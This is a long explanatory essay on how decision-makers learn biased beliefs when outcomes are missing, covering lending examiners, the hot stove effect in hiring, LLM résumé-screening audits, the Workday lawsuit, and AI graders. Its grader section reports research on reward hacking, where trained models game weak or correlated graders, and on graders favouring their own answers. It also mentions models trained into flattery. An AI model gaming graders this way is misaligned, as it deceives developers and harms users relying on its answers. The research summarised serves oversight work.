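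To answer that question, Dobbie and colleagues looked at marginal applicants, those whom a lenient examiner would approve and a strict one would refuse. If examiners are trying to maximise profit without bias, marginal applicants from every group should be equally profitable. If marginal immigrants bring in more profit than marginal applicants born in the country, examiners have been refusing immigrants who were worth approving. Comparing the average profit from each group would not show this, because one group might include more very safe borrowers, which would raise its average even if examiners used the same standard for everyone.

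Dobbie and colleagues found significant bias against immigrant and older applicants when they measured long-run profit, the lender's preferred measure, but no evidence of bias on the short-run measure the lender used to assess its examiners. They concluded that the bias probably came from a mismatch between the examiners' incentives and the lender's interests.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose marginal applicants from two groups each bring in £20 on their first loan, but those in one group typically return for three more loans, worth £30 each. Their long-run value is £110, compared with £20 for the other group. An examiner assessed only on first loans has no reason to prefer either group, so the short-run measure shows no bias. An examiner who cared about the lender's long-run profit would approve more people from the group that returns.

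The short-run measure is a surrogate for the long-run outcome, and here it is less reliable for some groups than for others. The lender could have approved every applicant and still missed the problem if it looked only at early results. Replacing the examiners with a model trained on the same measure would not help, because the model would make the same mistake more consistently, and testing it against that measure would not reveal the mistake. To find the problem, the lender would have to link each first decision to the customer's later loans and wait for those loans to be repaid.

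## Hiring: groups that are avoided and never retried

The lender that refused 200 creditworthy applicants was wrong about them from the start. An employer can learn the same kind of error from experience. It hires a few people of a type it hasn't hired before, they happen to do badly, and it stops hiring people like them. It then has no way to discover the error, because the evidence could come only from people it no longer hires.

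### The hot stove effect

Bad early impressions last because they lead to avoidance, which stops new evidence from arriving. Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove once and never sits on a stove again, even a cold one. An employer that overrates a type of candidate, by contrast, keeps hiring them and discovers the mistake.

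Suppose 70 percent of a certain type of candidate would succeed in a job, and an employer tries two of them and gives up on the type if both fail. The chance of two failures is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, so an employer that tries many such types will wrongly drop about one in eleven and never revise its opinion of them. A type that succeeds only 30 percent of the time has the same 9 percent chance of two early successes. The employer corrects only this second, favourable mistake, because it goes on to hire more of these candidates and most of them fail.

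The effect falls unequally even if this employer isn't prejudiced. Two failures barely change its estimate of a group from which it has hired hundreds of people, but if the first two people it hires from another group fail, it may stop hiring from that group. Denrell and March found that learning from experience is biased against new or risky alternatives.

Most employers do not avoid a group completely. A firm may prefer graduates of one university and hire a few from another only when too many of its first choices turn it down. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that hiring fewer people after a bad impression is enough to cause the bias. In the 70 percent example, suppose the employer hires ten more people if at least one of the first two succeeds, but only one more if both fail. It then estimates the success rate from all its hires of that type.

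| First two hires | How often this happens | Later hires | Average final estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both succeed | 49% | 10 | 75% |
| One succeeds | 42% | 10 | 67% |
| Both fail | 9% | 1 | 23% |

Weighted by how often each row occurs, the average estimate is about 67 percent. It would be exactly 70 percent if the employer hired ten more people in every case, because estimates that started with two failures would recover to 58 percent on average. The actual average is lower because the employer gets only one new result to dilute a bad first impression, compared with ten for a good one.

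Denrell found that the bias grows when results vary more and fades as the number of trials increases. An ideal learner, who gives small samples little weight, has no bias on average. But when results and prior expectations both follow a bell curve, more than half of such learners still estimate too low, balanced by a minority who estimate too high.

### A bonus for uncertainty

The obvious remedy is to try some candidates precisely because little is known about them. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) tested this idea on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants based on their written applications, and about one in ten interviews led to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13 percent of applicants but under 5 percent of hires.

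Li and colleagues built two models to predict whether the company would hire an applicant after an interview. Both started with the records of 2,617 people the company had interviewed in 2016 and 2017. Both then selected as many of the 39,947 later applicants as the recruiters had.

The conventional model selected the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. Firms commonly train such a model once and then leave it unchanged, but Li and colleagues updated theirs after every 100 applicants, using the results for the applicants it had selected. The model still learned nothing about the people it passed over.

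The other model added an exploration bonus:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is greatest for applicants whose characteristics are rare among past interviewees. Multiplying it by 1.96 puts the score at the top of a 95 percent confidence interval, so the model ranks applicants by how good they could plausibly be. In a simplified version with a single yes-or-no trait, the uncertainty for someone with the trait is

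√((1 − *q*) / (*n* × *q*))

where *n* is the number of past interviewees and *q* is the share who had the trait. If 50 of 1,000 had it, the bonus is about 0.27. An applicant with the trait and a 15 percent predicted chance then scores 0.42. Someone without the trait gets a bonus of only 0.01, so a 30 percent predicted chance gives a score of 0.31. The model interviews the applicant it knows less about.

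After 200 more interviews with applicants who have the trait, the group's bonus falls to 0.11. If those interviewed did as poorly as predicted, applicants with the trait now score 0.26, and the model ranks other applicants higher again. If 40 percent of those interviewed got the job, the prediction for the group rises and its members no longer need the bonus.

| Measure | Company's recruiters | Conventional model | Model with exploration bonus |
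| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black or Hispanic share of people selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of people selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated share hired after an interview | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both models were much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire. The conventional model more than halved the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic, while the model with an exploration bonus more than doubled it. Exploration seems to have resulted in about five fewer hires per 100 interviews, but the estimates over time were too noisy to distinguish the two models, and their results were almost identical by the end of the period.

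### Interviews that never took place

The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because nobody knows how rejected applicants would have done in an interview (the selective labels problem). Li and colleagues approached this problem in three ways that depend on different assumptions.

The simplest comparison included only people the company had interviewed. When the conventional model and the recruiters' usual preferences disagreed, the company hired 17 to 20 percent of the model's choices and 5 to 8 percent of the recruiters' choices. This comparison leaves out any hopeless applicants the recruiters had already rejected, so it doesn't count those rejections in the recruiters' favour.

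Li and colleagues also weighted the known results to estimate outcomes for all applicants. If recruiters had interviewed one in ten applicants with a particular kind of record, each of those interviews counted ten times, to represent that applicant and the nine who were not interviewed. This method produced the hiring rates in the table. It assumes that the data included everything important the recruiters knew, which is more believable here than for bail judges because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond the standard fields of an online form.

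That assumption could be tested because the company assigned applications to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot hidden talent, people chosen by the strict ones should have done better in interviews, but they did not. Among applicants who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient, the company more often hired those the models scored highly.

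The models could learn only from people whom the recruiters had also interviewed. If the exploring model picked 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it learned from those five. Neither model visibly learned much in 16 months. Li and colleagues therefore ran a simulation in which one group's quality improved until the company would have hired everyone in it. The exploring model detected the improvement much sooner than the conventional one. When they made a group's quality fall instead, the exploring model selected far fewer people from it.

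So the evidence that exploration corrects a false belief comes from a simulation, and no company has yet hired people with this model. Li and colleagues do cite some support from real workplaces, a 2017 study by Miller in which temporary affirmative action policies led to lasting gains in minority representation. This would happen if employers had underrated people they seldom hired, but the policies might also have changed who applied.

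### Language models that screen résumés

A language model that screens résumés has no exploration bonus, and it normally learns nothing from what happens to the people it recommends. Denrell and March found that the hot stove effect weakens when learning is imprecise or poorly remembered. A model set to give the same answer every time lacks the inconsistency that occasionally leads a recruiter to interview someone from a group they usually reject, which gives the group another chance.

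Because outcomes rarely reach these models, most of the evidence about their biases comes from audits. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asked 14 models whether to invite fictitious candidates to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. Most models also judged matched pairs of men and women. The table gives the differences in invitation rates, in percentage points, for some of the models.

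| Model | Difference by race | Difference by sex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.1 in favour of white candidates | 1.9 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None detected | 5.8 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 in favour of Black candidates | 2.1 in favour of women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.7 in favour of Black candidates | 0.2 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | None detected | None detected |

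The largest gap in favour of Black candidates was 3.0 points, for Llama-3.1-8B. A field experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of white candidates. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from before 2024, so it is weak evidence about its generation, but none of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white candidates.

Here the bias changed direction without outcome feedback. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text, first pushed models past neutrality and then brought them closer to it. An audit can guide such corrections because it takes hours instead of years, but it reveals only differences that somebody thought to test. A model that wrongly rejected everyone from little-known universities would pass an audit of names, and the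 mistake would be visible only in those applicants' later careers.

Other audits have also found a preference for women, but the results depend heavily on the test. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes Rozado's evaluation of 22 models across 70 professions, in which nearly all the models preferred women. However, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that six open-weight models scored women lower when a job posting stressed assertive, independent qualities. Postings with coded hints that some groups were unwelcome lowered the scores of non-white candidates. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the maximum), the effects were about 0.3 for sex and 0.65 to 0.76 for race. They came mainly from labels that stated the candidate's group, whereas Gao and colleagues used names. A model's bias in a published audit may therefore not match its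 bias on an employer's own job postings.

### Following the people hired

A few experiments follow applicants past the screening decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reviews one by Jabarian and Henkel, who randomly assigned 67,056 job applications to different interview arrangements, including interviews by an AI voice system or by a person. Human recruiters made the final decisions in both cases. AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers and 18 percent more applicants starting work and staying at least a month. Among workers whose productivity was recorded, the two groups were about equally productive.

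This is evidence that the AI interviews did not harm the quality of hiring, and it is much better evidence than an audit would provide. But the productivity records did not cover everyone hired, and the experiment involved only one provider and one kind of job. The experiment also could not show how rejected applicants would have performed, so it would not have revealed a group that both methods underrated.

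### Losing the second employer

When employers make independent decisions and one wrongly gives up on a group, the others can still discover the mistake. Suppose five employers each try two candidates from a group whose members succeed 70 percent of the time, and each gives up on the group if both fail. The chance that all five give up is less than 1 in 100,000. If they all follow a single model that rejects the group after two failures, the chance is 9 percent, unless the supplier first pools results from all five.

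*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the same supplier, pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought, and a model recommended about 58 percent of them. To build each model, pymetrics compared at least 50 of the employer's current staff with random people from its database. It did not need to know how rejected applicants would have performed. If an employer had stopped hiring a certain type of person, the model's examples of good candidates would include few people of that type.

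Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 percent were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently rejected 42 percent of applicants, the figure would have been about 3 percent, and if all four had used the same model, it would have been 42 percent. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none. The supplier used 42 of its models for more than one employer. Even its different models relied on the same game results, which it kept for 330 days.

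Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with the field experiment at 108 companies, where applicants were rejected by several employers no more often than chance would predict. The comparison probably overstates the effect of sharing a supplier. The experiment's fictitious applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, but real applicants differ in ability, so even independent employers would tend to reject some of the same people. In a simulation of 939 people and 495 models, every person received at least 52 recommendations, so applicants who looked elsewhere also had some chance of success. But they would have had to apply for about 25 positions to reduce the risk of getting no recommendations to 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

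The study also found racial disparities that the supplier's overall figures did not show. Under a common US guideline, a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate can prompt an investigation. Across all positions, Black applicants' rate was 90 percent of white applicants' rate, which is within the guideline. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about 11 percent of positions fell below the threshold for Black applicants, and those positions received 26 percent of the applications from Black applicants.

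### Mobley v. Workday

Applicants are now testing in court whether a software supplier is responsible for such results. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). The judge dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed claims that its tools disproportionately harmed protected groups to proceed.

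The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let applicants over 40 join an age discrimination claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 have done so. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring claims for wider classes of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed this on November 10 and also asked the judge to break up the age group. Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. The judge will hear both requests on March 9, 2027, and has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

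The case also shows how hard it is for outsiders to find out whether a hiring tool is biased. More than three years after Mobley sued, the public still doesn't know whether Workday's tools treated older applicants worse. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they received did not include it. Workday has bias-testing data, but the judge ruled in June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects it from disclosure, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

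### Who pays for exploration

An employer can reduce the hot stove effect by being slower to give up, but Denrell and March point out that it will then persist longer with poor choices. If the employer in the first example gave up after five failures in a row instead of two, its chance of wrongly dropping the type that succeeds 70 percent of the time would fall from 9 percent to 0.2 percent. With a type that succeeds only 10 percent of the time, the same rule would usually mean three more hires, nearly all of whom would fail.

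Exploring through interviews costs much less than through hires, and AI could reduce the cost further. In an experiment described in *Better Together* (2025), 46 percent of the candidates chosen by recruiters who saw reports from AI-led interviews passed a blind final interview, compared with 29 percent of those chosen by recruiters who saw only résumés and résumé scores. The difference is uncertain, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, but the recruiters with reports also chose people with weaker résumé scores. An inexpensive interview can therefore reveal good candidates whom a résumé screen would have rejected.

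Exploration also puts some other applicants at a disadvantage. In the exploration bonus example, someone with a 30 percent predicted chance loses an interview to someone with a 15 percent chance so that the employer can learn more. The first applicant could reasonably object. But without exploration, people with the rarer trait lose interviews because of how a few strangers performed, and they have as much reason to complain.

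The bonus also favors unusual applicants, who are not necessarily disadvantaged. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and sex from the exploring model's inputs, as an employer might do for legal reasons, the Black and Hispanic share of people selected fell from 24 to 14 percent, still higher than the share among those the recruiters selected. The Asian share rose from 43 to 63 percent, partly because Asian applicants' education and work histories looked more distinctive once the inputs no longer showed that they were Asian, as most applicants were.

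A quota, which guarantees representation more directly, worked poorly here. Li and colleagues made the conventional model's selections match the make-up of each batch of 100 applicants, and the estimated share hired after an interview fell to about 10 percent. The model had to select roughly one Black or Hispanic applicant from every batch, even when one batch contained several strong ones and the next contained none.

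Exploration also depends on a fair measure of success. The company's own interviewers decided whom to hire, and only 296 people in the training data had ratings of their later work. If interviewers underrate a group, interviewing more of its members will only reinforce the model's low estimate of the group.

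## AI graders: outcomes judged by systems with the same errors

When AI developers use one model to grade another's answers, they substitute a quick judgment for the actual outcome, much as an employer does when it measures hiring success by its interviewers' verdicts. They do this because no automatic test can settle whether a medical explanation is clear or an essay is persuasive, and having experts read hundreds of thousands of answers would take too long and cost too much. A grading model returns a score in seconds, about as fast as a software test, but it may make the same errors as the model it grades.

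### How a grade becomes a reward

Developers often give the grader a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. If a parent asks about a feverish baby, one criterion might be that the answer says when to seek emergency care. The grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and software combines the verdicts:

reward = (*w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₘ*s*ₘ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₘ)

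Here *s* is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the criterion's weight. Training then compares the rewards of several answers to the same question, as it does with test results. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures how often a grader gives all of these answers the same score, in which case the model learns nothing from them.

OpenAI describes graders as supplying rewards in training, scoring evaluations in testing and monitoring models in deployment. Anthropic bases its assessment of one model's alignment partly on automated monitoring of internal use and an automated audit of the model's behaviour. Customers also depend on graders when they choose a product by its benchmark scores. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found OpenAI's models were the most common graders in medical benchmarks.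 If closely related models do all these jobs, testing and monitoring can miss an error that was rewarded in training.

### The cost of a shared mistake

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. Two graders check the answers and, for simplicity, both approve every correct one. The first grader also approves 10 of the wrong answers. The second has learned many of the same mistakes as the model, so it approves 60 of them.

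| | Grader that misses a tenth of errors | Grader that repeats 60% of errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers approved | 10 (1% of all answers) | 60 (6% of all answers) |
| Accuracy the developer sees | 91% | 96% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The model gets a higher score from the worse grader. If training then removes every error that the grader can detect, the developer will see a perfect score even though 6 percent of the answers are still wrong.

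Training can also make a mistake more common when the model and the grader share it. Suppose the model answers a question correctly in six of eight attempts, and the grader makes the same mistake as the model did in the other two. The grader gives the two wrong answers a reward of 1 and the six correct ones a reward of 0. Subtracting the average reward of 0.25 gives each wrong answer an advantage of +0.75 and each correct one −0.25, so the model is trained toward a mistake it usually avoided.

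*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Averaging repeated grades reduces only the noise, so training can still exploit the bias.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and how 71 models answered 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on Hugging Face and 60 percent on Helm. Random choice among the wrong options would have produced about 13 and 33 percent, respectively. Errors were also correlated among 20 models that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

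The Helm figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the share of a model's errors that a grader would repeat. For example, if the grader also got wrong 70 percent of the questions the model missed, it would repeat 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent, of the model's errors.

After adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed more often than two average models, by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 14 on Helm. A better grader makes fewer mistakes, but those it makes may be harder for another good model to notice.

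A grader from a different company can still make the same errors as the model it grades. On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found, across 130 models, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure, called CAPA, covers all the questions, including those that only one model got wrong:

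CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree if each kept its accuracy but they made their errors independently. A CAPA score of 0 means the models agree no more than this, and 1 is the maximum. CAPA also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so two models that are almost undecided between the same two answers count as similar even if they choose different ones.

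The two measures can give opposite results. For example, two pairs of models might answer four-option questions, with every model right 90 percent of the time and fully confident in its answers.

| | Pair that is seldom wrong together but always gives the same wrong answer | Pair that is always wrong together but chooses wrong answers at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions both get wrong | 1% | 10% |
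| Agreement when both are wrong (Kim and colleagues) | 100% | 33% |
| CAPA (Goel and colleagues) | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Questions with the same wrong answer | 1% | 3.3% |

If one model in each pair graded the other by comparing answers with its own, the second pair would let through more than three times as many errors as the first, even though its models agree no more often than chance when both are wrong.

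Both studies found that these overlaps distort grades. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the grades overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer. They underestimated models more accurate than the grader, because correct answers were marked wrong wherever the grader was mistaken. A developer whose newest model is better than its grader could therefore lose some of the improvement by training on these grades.

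Goel and colleagues had nine models grade 39 others. As a grader, Qwen2.5-72B marked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B right 71 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67 percent. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama got 51 percent correct and Qwen2.5-7B got 41. Across all nine graders, models whose errors were more similar to the grader's got higher grades, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. This is a correlation, and Goel and colleagues note that proving the cause would require making a model less similar to the grader without making it less capable.

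### Models that grade their own answers

The overlap in errors is greatest when a model grades itself. Ansari and colleagues had eight recent models answer 620 real questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without knowing which model had written them. Every model favoured its own answers, and on average ranked them 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did.

The bias can't be explained by a model writing better answers, because the study compares ranks given to the same answer. The bias remained when the graders had no rubric. It weakened slightly when they were told which model had written each answer, so recognising a name can't be the main cause. One plausible explanation is that a model that gives little weight to a drug interaction both leaves it out of its own answer and fails to penalise the omission when grading. But the other seven graders aren't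 necessarily right, so the study measures disagreement rather than error.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 models as graders by asking them to read programs and predict whether each would pass particular software tests. Running the programs showed which predictions were wrong. GPT-5 was right about 97 percent of the tests, yet it overlooked failures in its own programs about 20 times as often as in those of unrelated models. Most of the other graders also favoured their own programs, but by much less. On a test of following simple instructions, the bias was statistically significant for only two of the 12 models.

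### When training on grades helps

Graded training can produce real improvements if the grader is good enough. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same small model with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they counted how many of the criteria that the grader newly judged as met a panel of three leading models unanimously judged as unmet.

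| Subject and grader | Rejected early in training | Rejected late in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine, weak grader | 39% | 65% |
| Science, weak grader | 63% | 75% |
| Medicine, stronger grader | 15–21% throughout | 15–21% throughout |
| Science, stronger grader | 19–28% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the stronger grader kept improving until training ended. The model trained with the weaker grader peaked partway through and then lost a quarter of its gains, while its grader's scores kept rising. The weaker grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. For example, both sometimes accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

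A model can also learn to satisfy a rubric in ways its writers did not intend. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model on medical questions with a rubric reward, then scored it on two sets of criteria. The first set resembled the training criteria. The second, which physicians wrote and the model never trained on, assessed whether the answer got the main decision right.

| Version of the model | Criteria like those in training | Physicians' criteria |
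| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| After training with the usual weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| After training with grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After training, the model wrote answers four times as long. It replied to "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. Under a weighted sum, many easy points can make up for missing an important one. The third version earned credit for a group of related criteria only if it met all of them, which undid some of the damage. A grader from the same family as the training grader also scored the answers as worse on the physicians' criteria than before, but it underestimated the decline.

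The same method worked well for writing. Two graders from different families compared the trained and untrained models' work, and neither preferred the untrained model in more than 2 percent of pairs. Both usually preferred the trained model in general dialogue too, though one only narrowly. But in science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1 percent of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90 percent. A developer who used only one of these graders would have quickly received an apparently clear result that depended on which grader they chose.

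Labels from a weaker model can help as well. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on smaller models' answers across 15 language tasks. The larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 percent, above the smaller models' 79.2 percent. The gains were largest on tasks where the two models' errors had differed most.

### Graders from different families or with different designs

One remedy for shared errors is to use a more varied set of graders. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five graders from different families reduced self-preference but did not remove it. The reduction came mainly from including better graders in the vote.

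Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information such a panel contains. If *k* graders' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the number of effective votes is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

When nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, the correlation *φ* was 0.391, so the nine graders were worth 2.18 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of graders with the same correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent, and on two other sets of questions the best member beat the panel. All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions, and about 9 percent of those unanimous answers were wrong. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so graders may do better on clearer ones.

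Graders can share errors even if they work differently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models on 5,003 verdicts that people had also made. The decision models return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text, while the language models can reason before answering. The language models repeated 96.0 percent of Jev's most confident errors and 86.5 percent of the Decider's. If the errors were independent, the expected rates would have been 50.3 and 47.9 percent.

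Some of Jev's confident mistakes may not be errors, because the human raters disagreed among themselves about most of them and may have followed conventions that the graders' instructions left out. But the overlap in graders' errors limits what a second grader can add. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated sending a decision model's uncertain verdicts to a language model. In their main tests, this improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader. It also saved money, because the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision model.

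Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a change of family may achieve little. If two models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of all false claims, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The study covered 15 open-weight models from five families. With one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Suppose two models each accept 10 percent of false claims. At a correlation of 0.36, they both accept 4.2 percent, and at 0.26, they both accept 3.3 percent. Replacing one with a model from the same family that accepts only 5 percent of false claims would lower the overlap more, to 2.9 percent.

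In the actual data, this method gave an overlap of 9.8 percent for models from the same family and 8.9 percent for models from different families. A second method showed no benefit from mixing families. The overlap for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so developers need to measure each pair's overlap instead of inferring it from who made the models.

### Contradictions and disagreements

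Measuring how much two models' errors overlap normally requires the right answers, which are missing where developers most need graders. Gorbett and colleagues measure part of the overlap without those answers by asking each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Exactly one is true, so two models that each accept both claims must have made the same mistake.

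In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of the ten, they also accept the true claim, which reveals the error, but in the other four they reject the true claim. No consistency check can find these "shared flips", because they look exactly like agreement on the truth.

With a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check caught 30 to 78 percent of their shared errors, depending on the dataset. It works worst on models that seldom contradict themselves, because nearly all of their shared errors are flips. The check also needs claims with clear opposites, which are easy to find for arithmetic but much harder for a page of medical advice.

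Disagreement between graders can also warn that one of them is unreliable. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) relies on the fact that two graders who disagree cannot both be right. If two graders each mark the same 100 answers as right or wrong and disagree about 30, they have made at least 30 mistakes between them, so at least one has made 15 or more. A developer who requires 90 percent accuracy then knows that at least one has failed, but not which. If both graders approve the same 60 wrong answers, they don't disagree about them, so those errors raise no alarm.

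Developers can run a similar comparison during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the model every 20 steps with both its training grader and a stronger grader from another family. A constant bias in either grader doesn't affect whether its scores rise or fall over time, so if the training grader's scores rise while the stronger grader's fall, the model is probably exploiting the training grader. Faults that both graders overlook would not make their scores diverge.

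### Human checks and later outcomes

People can find shared errors by checking answers that the graders approved. In the example with 1,000 questions, the grader that repeated the model's mistakes approved 960 answers, 60 of them wrong. Someone who checked 100 of those approved answers at random would find about six errors, compared with about one in 100 answers approved by the better grader. Someone who checked only rejected answers would find none of the 60 errors.

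Reviewers can also start with the answers that the models approved with the least confidence, since these are the most likely to be wrong. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, about 10 percent of the claims that two models accepted were false. Among the least confident tenth of those acceptances, 23 percent were false. This ranking will still miss errors that the models make confidently.

Kohli cites a proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that if an AI grader is no more capable than the model it grades, no statistical correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. If estimating a model's accuracy would take 1,000 expert verdicts without a grader, it would still take at least 500 with such a grader. Experts can also be wrong, and ordinary users' ratings helped make ChatGPT flatter people.

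Later outcomes can expose a mistake that all graders and human reviewers share. Pombal and colleagues used software tests to do this for programs, and the eventual answers to forecasting questions could do it for a grader that scores forecasts. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each combination of model and grader against true answers, because a grader may score one model accurately and another far too high. But a correction based on programs may not apply to medical advice, and none of the medical studies described here followed patients to see whether the advice had helped. A clinic that used a grader to decide which advice to send would also face the selective labels problem, because it would have no outcomes for the advice the grader rejected.

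## Political and moral leanings: correction where no outcome exists

No later event can show that a model was wrong to value equality above liberty, or one person's life above another's, whereas a patient's outcome can eventually show that medical advice was bad even though every grader approved it. Developers still change such leanings deliberately, sometimes between one model and the next, so correction does not always require outcome feedback.

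### Beliefs and preferences

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 16 questions that psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Ten concerned beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely or how much a small sample can prove. The rational answers to these follow from the evidence and the rules of probability. The other six concerned preferences, such as how strongly to avoid losses or unknown odds, and how much to favour money now over money later.

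One preference question has two parts. In the first, someone receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, they receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. In both parts, the choice is between ending with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people nevertheless take the certain gain in the first and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed this pattern in all 100 of their attempts, while Llama 3 70B never did.

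The table counts the questions on which each family's main model gave one kind of answer more than half the time.

| Model | Preference questions answered as most people do (of 6) | Belief questions answered rationally (of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

More advanced models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs but more humanlike answers to questions about preferences. Among the less advanced models, Gemini 1.0 Pro answered only two belief questions rationally, and Claude 2 matched people's answers on only one preference question.

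We would expect this split if feedback corrects biases. A probability puzzle has an answer that can be calculated, so training can reward the correct answer. For a preference, the only available feedback may be what human raters like. Bini and colleagues similarly suggest that training on human ratings makes models' preferences more human-like. For beliefs, they suggest that larger models trained on more data are better at working out the statistics. They tested neither idea. The belief questions are also famous, so newer models may have been trained on more explanations of the answers.

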